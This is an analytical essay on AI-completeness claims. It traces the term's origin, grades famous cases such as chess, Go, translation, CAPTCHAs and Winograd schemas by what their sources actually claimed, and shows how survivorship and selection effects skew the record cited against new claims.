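# Survivorship and selection effects in the track record of AI-completeness claims

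## What is an AI-completeness claim, and what is its track record used to argue?

Artificial intelligence researchers call a task "AI-complete" when they believe that no machine will do it well until machines have general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with that ability is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The standard examples of AI-complete tasks are understanding ordinary language and seeing as well as a person does. Chess is mostly cited as a warning, because a computer that could do nothing else beat the world champion after some people had thought that first-rate chess needed general intelligence.

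When somebody makes a new AI-completeness claim, people cite an informal list of earlier cases, the tally, which includes chess, translation and a handful of similar tasks. They reply that the same thing was said about chess. The strength of that reply depends on how cases got onto the list, and nobody picked them at random.

### A term borrowed from complexity theory

Complexity theory is the study of how the work a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in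 NP.

The computer scientist Fanya S. Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". Mallery (1988) credits her in a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a survey of computer models of international politics. The paper calls understanding natural language text AI-complete, and explains that the term marks a problem as equal in difficulty to the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people". Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier in his dissertation on programs that daydream. He wrote that daydreaming was one more AI-complete problem, and that solving any one problem in AI would lead to solutions to all the others.

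By 1992, Stuart Shapiro's article in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* had a section on AI-complete tasks. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, quotes Shapiro's reasons for four of them: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. He hedged on vision, writing that general intelligence may be necessary if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough.

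The analogy to NP-completeness is loose. In complexity theory, a proof shows that one problem translates into another. Mueller and Mallery had no such proof for daydreaming or for language, and they used the label to express a judgment about difficulty (Yampolskiy and others have since attempted formal definitions). Unlike an NP-completeness theorem, a judgment that a task is AI-complete can be refuted by engineering. Under Mueller's gloss, the judgment is wrong if somebody builds a machine that does the task and the rest of AI does not follow.

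Early users of the term also allowed that systems short of general intelligence could be useful. Mallery expected a series of increasingly sophisticated language systems before the full solution. People would have to reword texts so that the machine could process them, but less so as the systems improved. He applied "AI-complete" to the whole task, done on any text without such help. A usable claim therefore needs to include a standard as well as a task. For example, "machines will not translate" can't be checked until it includes a standard such as translating novels as well as a professional does.

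### The claim as an order of events

Definitions of "AI-complete" differ in strength. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, has long defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" human-level machine intelligence. In *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Costanza R go further and define solving such a problem as equivalent to creating AGI. Equivalence adds the claim that general intelligence would be enough for the task. That claim is easy to accept, since general intelligence just is the ability to do most of what people can do, so the dispute is over whether the task needs general intelligence.

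One can write the testable part as an order of events. Let t(T) be the time at which a machine first does task T at the stated standard, and t(G) the time at which machines first have general intelligence, with either one infinite if the thing never happens. An AI-completeness claim is then

t(T) ≥ t(G).

This claim gives no date, so someone can hold it whether they expect general intelligence in five years or five hundred. It is also slightly weaker than "T needs general intelligence". A task that doesn't need general intelligence might still be automated only after it arrives because nobody bothered to do it sooner, and the order would then hold for a reason unrelated to difficulty. But if the task is automated before general intelligence arrives, it did not need general intelligence.

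Anyone who looks at such a claim at some time s will find it in one of these states:

- **Fallen:** a machine has done the task, and the system that did it does not count as generally intelligent. In symbols, t(T) ≤ s and t(T) < t(G).
- **Open:** no machine has done the task, and general intelligence has not arrived either. Both t(T) and t(G) are later than s.
- **Vindicated:** a machine has done the task, but only once general intelligence had arrived, so that t(G) ≤ t(T) ≤ s.

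(There is a leftover combination, in which general intelligence is here and the task is still undone. Nothing can then make the claim false, though it joins the vindicated ones only when a machine does the task.)

The claim that playing chess well requires general intelligence is easy to assess. It was refuted when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, since nobody thought the machine was generally intelligent.

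### The argument from the record

People who bring up chess against a new claim often leave the inference unstated. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. People who knew the field claimed, of chess, translation and various other tasks, that machines would not do them before machines had general intelligence.
2. Machines came to do those tasks, and the machines that did them were not generally intelligent.
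3. So AI-completeness claims have mostly turned out false.
4. The new claim, about a task that machines cannot do yet, is a claim of the same kind.
5. So the new claim is probably false too, and a narrow system (one that handles a single task or a small family of tasks) will probably do the task first.

Roitblat (2025) gives a recent version of the chess example in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, but the programs that succeeded, Roitblat writes, "were narrowly focused on traversing a tree of potential moves and counter moves". Such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that leads to the best position if the opponent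 plays well. This procedure would help only with games of that sort.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the same history to suggest a different conclusion from (5). Bostrom observes that a surprisingly simple algorithm was enough for expert chess, and he finds it tempting to speculate that the same might be true of other abilities, including general reasoning. If general reasoning does have a simple algorithm, general intelligence may arrive early, so narrow systems need not be the first to do the next task.

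Roitblat instead argues that a machine's success at a test is no evidence of general intelligence, because the result doesn't show how the system achieved it, and it may have used a trick that works only for that test. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, makes a similar point about people who hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. She calls the error the "first-step fallacy", a name she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and repeats his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. Both writers warn against reading too much into tasks that machines have already done. The argument from the record starts from the same fact about chess but draws a conclusion by induction about tasks that machines have not yet done, and this induction needs to be defended.

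Important decisions can depend on that induction. Suppose that a cure for a disease depends on a research task that people call AI-complete. If they are right, getting the cure requires building general intelligence and accepting whatever dangers come with it. If they are wrong, a specialised system could deliver the cure, and a society nervous about general intelligence could put off building it without giving up the cure. Someone who trusts the tally too much may wait decades for a narrow tool that never comes, while someone who ignores it may build or approve a far more dangerous machine than the task required.

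Premise 4, that the new claim is of the same kind as the old ones, can be disputed directly. Chess and Go are what Herbert Simon called well-structured problems. They have a definite test for success, a fixed set of moves, and a space of positions that a programmer can specify completely. Roitblat contrasts them with problems that have no agreed formulation, such as whether to protect Venice by raising the city, installing flood barriers or cutting carbon emissions. If the claims that failed were mostly about well-structured tasks, their failure is rather weak evidence about the others.

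But Roitblat also holds that when AI methods are applied to a messy problem, it is usually because people have first simplified it into a well-structured one. On that account, the general intelligence behind the solution came from the designers. This seems to me to help the argument from the record as much as it hurts it, since the question about a new task becomes whether clever people can find a simplification that keeps what matters, as they did for chess.

 

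The point about structure therefore both helps and hurts the argument from the record. Mitchell divides the tasks differently. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages, have proved relatively easy for machines, while tasks that people do without thinking have proved hard. Her 2021 examples of the second kind were making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation. Conversation has since become relatively easy for machines, which is some reason not to rely too heavily on the division.

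### Base rates and the demolition ledger

Judging a new claim by the record of past ones means using a base rate, the share of cases in a group that turned out a given way, as a starting estimate for the new case. The group is called the reference class, and choosing it is often the hard part because every case belongs to many groups. Someone who expects a narrow system to do the next task soon is predicting that an AI-completeness claim will fail, and the tally of past claims makes that prediction look sound. But the same prediction is also an optimistic forecast about AI, and Mitchell lists failed forecasts of that kind too. Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and *Business Insider* predicted ten million self-driving cars by 2020.

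Even with the right reference class, the known cases may not be representative of it. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when a case's outcome, or something linked to it, affects whether the case enters the sample. In survivorship bias, the best-known variety, the failures have disappeared and people mistake the survivors for the whole group.

Old houses are an everyday example. Suppose builders put up 100 houses on a street in 1900, 20 still stand, and 18 of those are solid. A visitor who judges by the surviving houses will conclude that 90% of the houses of that period were solid. If the other 80 came down because they were damp and crooked, the right figure is 18%.

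The tally lists only AI-completeness claims that have fallen. Someone who took a demolition contractor's ledger for the history of a street would conclude that houses from 1900 do not last, because every house in the ledger is gone. People who cite the tally make a similar mistake, reversing the usual survivorship bias by counting the losses and overlooking the survivors. The list would be the same whether ten claims had fallen out of twelve ever made or out of two hundred. Supporting premise 3, that AI-completeness claims have mostly turned out false, requires the number of claims ever made, which the tally does not contain.

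Claims that still stand drop out of view because they produce no event to report, whereas Deep Blue's victory had a date and an audience. In the Jargon File, two such claims stayed open for twelve years while little in the entry changed except the year. The 1991 entry, as Yampolskiy quotes it, gave vision and natural language as its examples and added that all attempts "so far (1991)" to solve them had foundered. The year in brackets is 1993 in the 1993 version of *AI-complete* and 2003 in a later version of *AI-complete*, with almost the same wording around it.

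The track record people cite also leaves out obscure claims, whether or not they proved correct. Yampolskiy's list of problems conjectured in print to be AI-complete includes machine translation, dreaming, ubiquitous computing and change management for biomedical ontologies. People arguing about AI-completeness often bring up chess, but they are unlikely to mention biomedical ontologies.

The tally also misses some claims that fell. *Superintelligence* repeats a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that people stop calling something AI once it works. If ordinary software took over a task that someone had once thought AI-complete, the claim may have fallen without anyone noticing. Including these missing claims cannot raise the tally's share of fallen claims above 100%, but correcting the count by adding only the open claims would make that share too low.

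## Who claimed that chess, Go, translation and the other famous examples needed general intelligence?

A task that machines have done counts against AI-completeness claims only if someone had claimed that it needed general intelligence, and people who cite the famous examples rarely check. Several of the texts behind these examples predict only that a task will be hard, or that machines will take a long time to do it.

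A forecast that a task will take a long time can be badly wrong without making any claim about general intelligence. An AI-completeness claim says that machines won't do a task before general intelligence arrives, or t(T) ≥ t(G). A 1997 forecast that Go will take a hundred years says only that t(T) ≥ 2097. Someone could make that forecast while expecting general intelligence to take a thousand years, and so expect a narrow machine to win at Go first. Claims of impossibility are harder to classify, because if t(T) is infinite, t(T) ≥ t(G) holds automatically. "Machines will never translate well" therefore implies the same order of events as an AI-completeness claim, even if the person who said it never thought about general intelligence.

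A claim counts as *explicit* if a text from the time gives the order of events or an equivalent, or calls the task AI-complete. It counts as *weaker* if the text ties the task to human intelligence, or describes it as out of reach, without giving that order. It counts as *attributed afterwards* if only later or second-hand accounts link the task to general intelligence.

### Chess

Hofstadter's claim about chess, one of ten speculations about AI in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is the clearest. He asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no, because any programs that could would also do other things. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside the system one is working in,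 and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to chess. The claim is explicit because it gives a task, a standard and an order of events.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, as Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine*. It examined some 200 million positions a second. About a year earlier, after Kasparov had won their first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to Hofstadter's book in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and pointed out that Deep Blue could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

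The older text that people quote is a 1958 paper on chess programs by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the "core of human intellectual endeavor". This claim is about what the builders would have learned, and it leaves open whether the machine could do anything besides play chess.

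Simon's forecasts suggest that he expected computers to master chess before they reached general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Taken at face value, this and his 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do imply a chess champion by 1967 and something like general intelligence by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that the 1960 remark was about general intelligence, since Simon went on to list work that people would keep. If Simon had thought chess needed general intelligence, he would not have expected chess to come first, so the 1958 sentence is at most a weaker claim.

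### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, a New York Times reporter explained in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) why the same approach would fail at Go. A player chooses among about 35 legal moves on average in chess and about 200 in Go. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half for each move. It would also have had trouble judging the positions it reached, because Go has no equivalent of counting queens and pawns.

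The article is best remembered for a line from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked the game, who said "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut was predicting how long it would take. The reporter went further, writing that a decent program would need the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence, and that victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". This is close to a claim of AI-completeness, but it belongs with the weaker claims because general intelligence could still be a long way off when a program beat the champion.

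Go programmers are better witnesses than an astrophysicist. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the reporter that a programmer had to make the program "play smart like a person". His own attempt recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and drew on about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, all of them specific to Go. Fotland said in The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that a strong Go program would teach us more than a strong chess program about making computers think like people, but he was trying to win at Go with a specialised program.

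AlphaGo, a specialised program built at Google, defeated the Go master Lee Sedol in March 2016, nineteen years after Hut suggested that such a win might take a century. Its neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples, trained on millions of moves by human players and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo combined these networks with a search that samples possible continuations at random. In The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016), Hut admitted that he had been "way off", and the same reporter took back the remark about the real thing.

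### Translation and word senses

The famous claim about translation comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation at MIT. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toys. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

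Bar-Hillel argued that the neighbouring words do not settle the meaning, so the machine would need the facts. But people know indefinitely many facts, because they keep inferring new ones. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Supplying a machine with all this knowledge would mean giving it a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and to build systems in which a human editor corrects the machine's draft.

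Bar-Hillel wavered on whether fully automating translation was impossible or only out of reach for now. The word "imaginable" suggests he thought it impossible, but he also called full automation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future. He granted that one could envisage a machine making the right inferences, though nobody had seriously proposed how. He wavered in his other writings too. Bar-Hillel (1953) ruled out accurate automatic translation only for the near future. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, held that a good translator of novels needs imagination, some creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and culture. By 1962 he thought that machine translation even of scientific texts would never approach the quality of qualified people's work (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

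He did not write anywhere in the 1960 paper that a machine with general intelligence would have to come first, or that such a machine could do the job. His claim is therefore weaker in the sense used here, although "never" is logically stronger than "not before general intelligence". Other writers later called machine translation "AI-complete", which is why it is on Yampolskiy's list. A generous auditor could reclassify translation as explicit because of those writers, but the text that people quote doesn't justify the change.

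Machine translation improved gradually. By 2016, according to The New York Times, anyone with a smartphone could get a rough translation between many languages. Researchers had set aside the question of what understanding is and used computers to find which words and phrases tend to correspond in texts that people had already translated. Language models have since learned enough about boxes and pens from enormous quantities of text to easily recognize that "pen" means a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example. He was arguably right that the machine would need something like an encyclopedia, but wrong that nobody could supply it.

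Choosing the right meaning of "pen" is an instance of word-sense disambiguation, which appears separately on lists of AI-complete problems. The usual citation is a 1998 survey, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Word Sense Disambiguation*, in which Ide and Véronis wrote that the problem "has been described as" AI-complete, meaning that one could solve it only by first solving all the difficult problems in AI. They did not name anyone who had described it that way. The next person they name in the passage is Bar-Hillel, who wrote more than twenty years before the term existed.

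Ide and Véronis didn't endorse the description either. They wrote their survey because methods were developing rapidly, and they mention a program from 1965 that chose the right sense about 90% of the time by calculating the most probable sense in texts on a given subject. By an easy enough standard, a simple formula had done the task before anybody called it AI-complete. There is also no agreed standard. Kilgarriff argued in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* that a word has a definite set of senses only relative to some human purpose, so a machine can't simply "get the senses right". The claim counts as attributed afterwards because it has no named author and the achievement has no date.

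### Tests meant to tell people from machines

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking visitors to type a distorted word. Later accounts of AI-completeness often cite CAPTCHAs as a practical use for AI-complete problems, and give as their source a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, *CAPTCHA*. *CAPTCHA* does not use the term. It defines an AI problem as hard if no current program solves at least a given fraction δ of its instances within a given time τ, and the AI community agrees that such a program would be hard to find.

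The word "current" limits this claim to the present. Luis von Ahn and his co-authors explained that they could not claim more because nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They expected their problems to be solved too. Most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved, they wrote. They saw this as an advantage, since breaking a CAPTCHA would mean progress on a useful problem. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already broken one, with a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time.

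*Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, a report from the time, says that a good CAPTCHA uses a problem that researchers are confident will stay unsolved for a very long time. Neither text connects the problem to general intelligence, so the claim that CAPTCHAs were AI-complete is another that was attributed later.

Hector Levesque did make the connection. In a 2011 paper he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions about pronouns. One of them uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" does no better than guessing. Levesque also required that word associations not be enough to give the answer, which he thought left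 common sense as the only way to find it.

Isaak and Michael, in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, report Levesque's conclusion that anything which correctly answers a series of Winograd schema questions is probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". This is an explicit AI-completeness claim, since it implies that no machine will pass the test before machines can think fully, but with two reservations. Levesque called the conclusion only probable, and full-bodied thinking may not be quite the same as general intelligence.

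*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance in a public contest in 2016. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and in November another reached 90.1%. Researchers had trained both models further on similar questions. Kocijan had built the first of these models, and Davis had written most of the schemas. They and their co-authors concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

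A defender of Levesque could say that machines were never given the test he had in mind. Kocijan and colleagues concede that it is hard to check whether a schema excludes shortcuts, partly because nobody had specified which texts to use when deciding whether two words tend to appear together. But the same defence could be made for almost any AI-completeness claim, because such claims fail precisely when someone discovers that the task has shortcuts.

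### Vision

Early AI researchers mostly did not consider vision the highest form of intelligence. Mitchell quotes Simon's opinion that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, which he said is the time it takes to recognise your mother. The explicit claim that building a system that sees as well as a person is AI-complete came later, in the 1991 Jargon File entry. Shapiro made a hedged version of the claim in 1992.

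People who count vision among the disproved claims are usually thinking of narrower tasks. By 2016 ordinary photo software could sort pictures by whose face was in them, and image recognition using neural networks was a routine product. But Mitchell also describes how tiny changes to an image, some of them invisible to people, could make such a system misidentify what it showed. No system built only for vision has matched human vision across the full range of tasks, so the Jargon File's explicit claim has not clearly been disproved.

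### What is left of the tally

| Task | Source | What it claimed | What machines did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | The builder of a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by fast search | Weaker |
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone will have general intelligence | As above | Explicit |
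| Go | The New York Times, 1997 | A win over a champion would be a sign that AI was starting to match the real thing | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 with neural networks and search | Weaker |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Fully automatic, high-quality translation is out of reach | Rough translation was common by 2016; language models have since improved on it | Weaker |
| Word senses | Ide and Véronis, 1998 | Unnamed people had called the task AI-complete | Statistical methods improved gradually, with no agreed date of success | Attributed afterwards |
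| CAPTCHAs | von Ahn and colleagues, 2003 | No current program can do it, and experts agree that it is hard | A program already passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time | Attributed afterwards |
| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | Whatever answers them is probably thinking as people do | Language models passed 90% in 2019 | Explicit |
| Vision | The Jargon File, 1991 | Seeing as well as a person is AI-complete | Narrow systems do parts of the task | Explicit |

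The table has eight claims about seven tasks. Three of the claims are explicit, three are weaker, and two are attributions after the fact. The explicit claims are about chess, Winograd schemas and vision. No narrow system has met the standard for vision, so two of the explicit claims have fallen. That count drops to one, Hofstadter's speculation about chess, if Levesque's "probably" disqualifies his claim about Winograd schemas, and rises to three if the later label on translation is accepted.

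The examples were selected for their fame, so two fallen claims out of three explicit ones can't be treated as a base rate. The small number of explicit claims does weaken premise 1 of the argument from the record, that people who knew the field had made such claims about chess, translation and the rest. The quoted texts don't support that premise for most of the tasks that people usually name.

### How attribution after the fact adds fallen claims

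When a narrow machine does something impressive, writers look for someone who thought it couldn't. They find a remark that the task was very hard, or a hundred years off, and retell it as a belief that the task needed general intelligence. Nobody has a reason to look for such remarks about tasks that machines still can't do. So the retelling adds refuted claims to the record, but hardly any claims about unsolved tasks.

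Suppose people made 10 explicit AI-completeness claims, of which 4 have fallen, so the true share of fallen claims is 40%. Suppose they also called 20 other tasks hard, without mentioning general intelligence, and machines have since done 10 of these. If later writers misremember 6 of those 10 as AI-completeness claims, the record will show 16 claims with 10 fallen, or about 63%. Including every open claim doesn't remove this error, because the 6 misremembered cases still count toward both the fallen claims and the total.

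People have described CAPTCHAs as AI-complete problems put to practical use, which makes every broken CAPTCHA look like a failed claim of AI-completeness, even though the inventors had predicted that the tests would break.

Repetition then makes one remark look like the opinion of a whole field. The newspaper printed Hut's estimate of a hundred years in 1997 and again in 2016, when the reporter added that this had been "the prevailing wisdom". In India, the Deccan Herald reprinted a shortened version with the same quotation and comment. Someone who searches for what people used to think about Go will find several articles that all go back to one conversation with an astrophysicist.

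### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

A field can share an assumption so completely that nobody bothers to state it in print. Perhaps most researchers in 1975 thought that first-rate chess needed general intelligence, and Hofstadter was just the one who wrote it down. If so, a count of explicit texts understates how often experts have been wrong.

The best evidence concerns chess. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled in 1983 that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 60s were "explicit in their faith" that whoever got to the essence of great chess would reach the core of human intellectual behaviour. Feigenbaum had been Simon's student. He and McCorduck were writing fourteen years before Deep Blue won, so its victory cannot have influenced their memory. But their wording is so close to the 1958 paper's that they may have been paraphrasing it, in which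 case their recollection is not a second piece of evidence.

It also describes a somewhat different belief. The researchers in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's account thought they could isolate the principles of intelligence in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other things. On this view, the chess machine would come before general intelligence. Deep Blue counted against this belief, since it played superb chess without revealing any such principles. But someone could be wrong about where chess research would lead without believing that a chess champion had to be able to discuss poetry.

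Davis wrote that Hofstadter's prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him. That caveat is fair, because Deep Blue had nearly caught up with Kasparov by the time he wrote, and it is easy to remember having doubted a prediction that is visibly failing. Hofstadter's own testimony is harder to discount because he was admitting that he had been wrong. He told a reporter in February 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. The two accounts show that the belief was real but not unanimous, though two people are too few to show how common it was.

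Contrary to a widespread belief, the common expert error about translation at the time was to think it too easy. Bar-Hillel complained in 1960 that many of his fellow researchers thought full automation was close. When he put the pen example to colleagues, they first asked why one shouldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. In 1962 he described those who shared his pessimism as a "small but apparently growing minority".

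The Winograd Schema Challenge attracted favourable interest from researchers and the press, but it also met with doubts from the start. Kocijan and colleagues record that Ed Hovy thought in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Craig Boutilier asked its proposers whether they would really consider a machine intelligent for passing. Hofstadter, who had explicitly claimed that chess needed general intelligence, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that people would invent "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to pass the test without solving the problem of understanding. Davis remembered finding Hofstadter's claim about chess far-fetched.

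Some people expected a technique to be enough for Go, too. *A new benchmark for artificial intelligence*, written before any program had beaten the best human players, suggested that a new strategy might let one do so. Although "the prevailing wisdom" may be a fair description of how long people thought Go would take, it doesn't accurately describe what they thought a winning program would have to be.

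Unwritten beliefs therefore deserve some weight in the case of chess and rather little in the others. A count that includes them must also include unwritten beliefs about tasks that machines have not done. Many people would say, if asked, that a machine would need general intelligence to bring up a child or govern a country well, and most of them have never published anything about it.

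## Can such a claim be scored as correct before general intelligence exists?

Suppose someone publishes the claim that no machine will bring up a child well until machines have general intelligence. If the claim is true and general intelligence takes another fifty years, the claim will remain unresolved until then, because nothing that happens in the meantime can confirm it. If the claim is false, a narrow system could refute it next year.

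Before general intelligence arrives, at time t(G), every claim that has been resolved has been refuted. Someone who bets against every AI-completeness claim, on terms that settle when a machine does the task, will win every bet that settles before t(G). Her record would be just as perfect if nearly all the claims were true, though fewer of her bets would settle.

### A hundred claims over twenty years

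Take 100 AI-completeness claims, 50 of them false in the sense that a narrow system could do the task. Suppose that each false claim still open has a 5% chance of falling in any given year, and that general intelligence does not arrive. A false claim then has a chance of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of still being open after 20 years, so the expected number of fallen claims is

50 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 32.

The other 68 are open. Of these, 50 are true and 18 are false ones that nobody has refuted yet. The same calculation with other numbers of false claims gives:

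| False claims out of 100 | Fallen after 20 years | Open | Vindicated | Share of resolved claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 32 | 68 | 0 | 100% |
| 90 | 58 | 42 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how many of the claims are true. Whichever row describes the world, all the resolved claims will have turned out wrong, as long as at least one has fallen. The number of fallen claims does differ between rows, but using it to estimate how many claims are true requires knowing how many claims people made and how fast false ones fall.

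Premise 3 of the argument from the record is that AI-completeness claims have mostly turned out false. If it covers only resolved claims, it is therefore true by construction and doesn't support the conclusion.

Suppose general intelligence arrives just after the twentieth year, and the new machines quickly do all the remaining tasks. With 50 false claims, the record then has 32 claims refuted and 68 vindicated, so the share of settled claims recorded as wrong drops from 100% to 32%. With 10 false claims, it drops to 6%. Both figures are somewhat too low, because general intelligence arrived before anyone had built the narrow systems that would have refuted a few of the false claims. But unlike the earlier 100%, they depend on how many claims were false.

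Whether a drop like this has already begun depends on what one thinks of language models.

### When a general-purpose model does the task

Deep Blue was an easy case because it was clearly not generally intelligent. Success by a general-purpose model, which people use for many tasks it was not specifically built to do, is harder to score. Such success refutes the claim that a task needed general intelligence only if the model does not count as generally intelligent.

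Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, describes such a case in *What Is Intelligence?*, a book published by Antikythera. In 2015 his team began working on models that guess the next word as someone types on a phone. He recalls that everybody knew such models would stay mediocre, because people in the field understood text prediction to be AI-complete. Some blanks are easy to fill ("Humpty ___"). Others take arithmetic, such as giving the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies, or a sense of what Jen's friends might decide to do when she hasn't gone outside for days after her dog died. Then in 2021 came LaMDA, a very large next-word predictor that Google had trained on text from the internet. It passed a range of aptitude tests and could carry on an interesting conversation, if an imperfect one. (Agüera y Arcas doesn't name anyone who had made the claim in print, so it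 counts as attributed afterwards.)

Some researchers believed that predicting text well requires general intelligence, and that general intelligence was decades or even centuries away. Together, these beliefs implied that text prediction would stay poor for a long time. It didn't, so at least one of them was wrong, but LaMDA's success doesn't show which.

Agüera y Arcas gives up the belief about timing. In his view, training an excellent next-word predictor seemingly produced a real AI. That would make t(T) = t(G), which satisfies t(T) ≥ t(G), so the claim would be correct. Someone who thinks LaMDA lacked general intelligence can keep the belief about timing and conclude that text prediction never needed general intelligence. The two can agree about everything LaMDA did and still score the claim in opposite ways.

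Agüera y Arcas also has an argument that doesn't require a machine to succeed first. One can rewrite any test that can be put into words as a set of blanks, so a machine that filled in every kind of blank as well as people do could do any task that people do at a keyboard. Computer scientists use similar translations between problems to prove NP-completeness, and if the argument works, it gives a reason to accept the claim before general intelligence exists. But the standard must be demanding, because a model can do fairly well on ordinary text by getting the easy blanks right. The argument also leaves out tasks away from the keyboard, such as folding laundry.

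Human beings may be a counterexample to the idea that linguistic ability brings all other cognitive abilities with it. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models, unlike people, have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning.

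Even if he is right about the order of events, the task may not have needed a general-purpose model. Once people have a model that does nearly everything, they have little reason to find out whether a narrower system would have been enough.

### Who counts the models of 2025 and 2026 as general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They contrasted programs built for one task, such as Deep Blue for chess and SYSTRAN for translation, with models that can do a task from a description or a few examples. They expected later generations to see these models much as we see ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could be programmed to do many tasks.

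Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they proposed three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that the leading models had met the lower two, and that few people ever meet the third. They also see no reason to demand that a machine do every cognitive task, because no individual person can.

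In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or specified a test for it.

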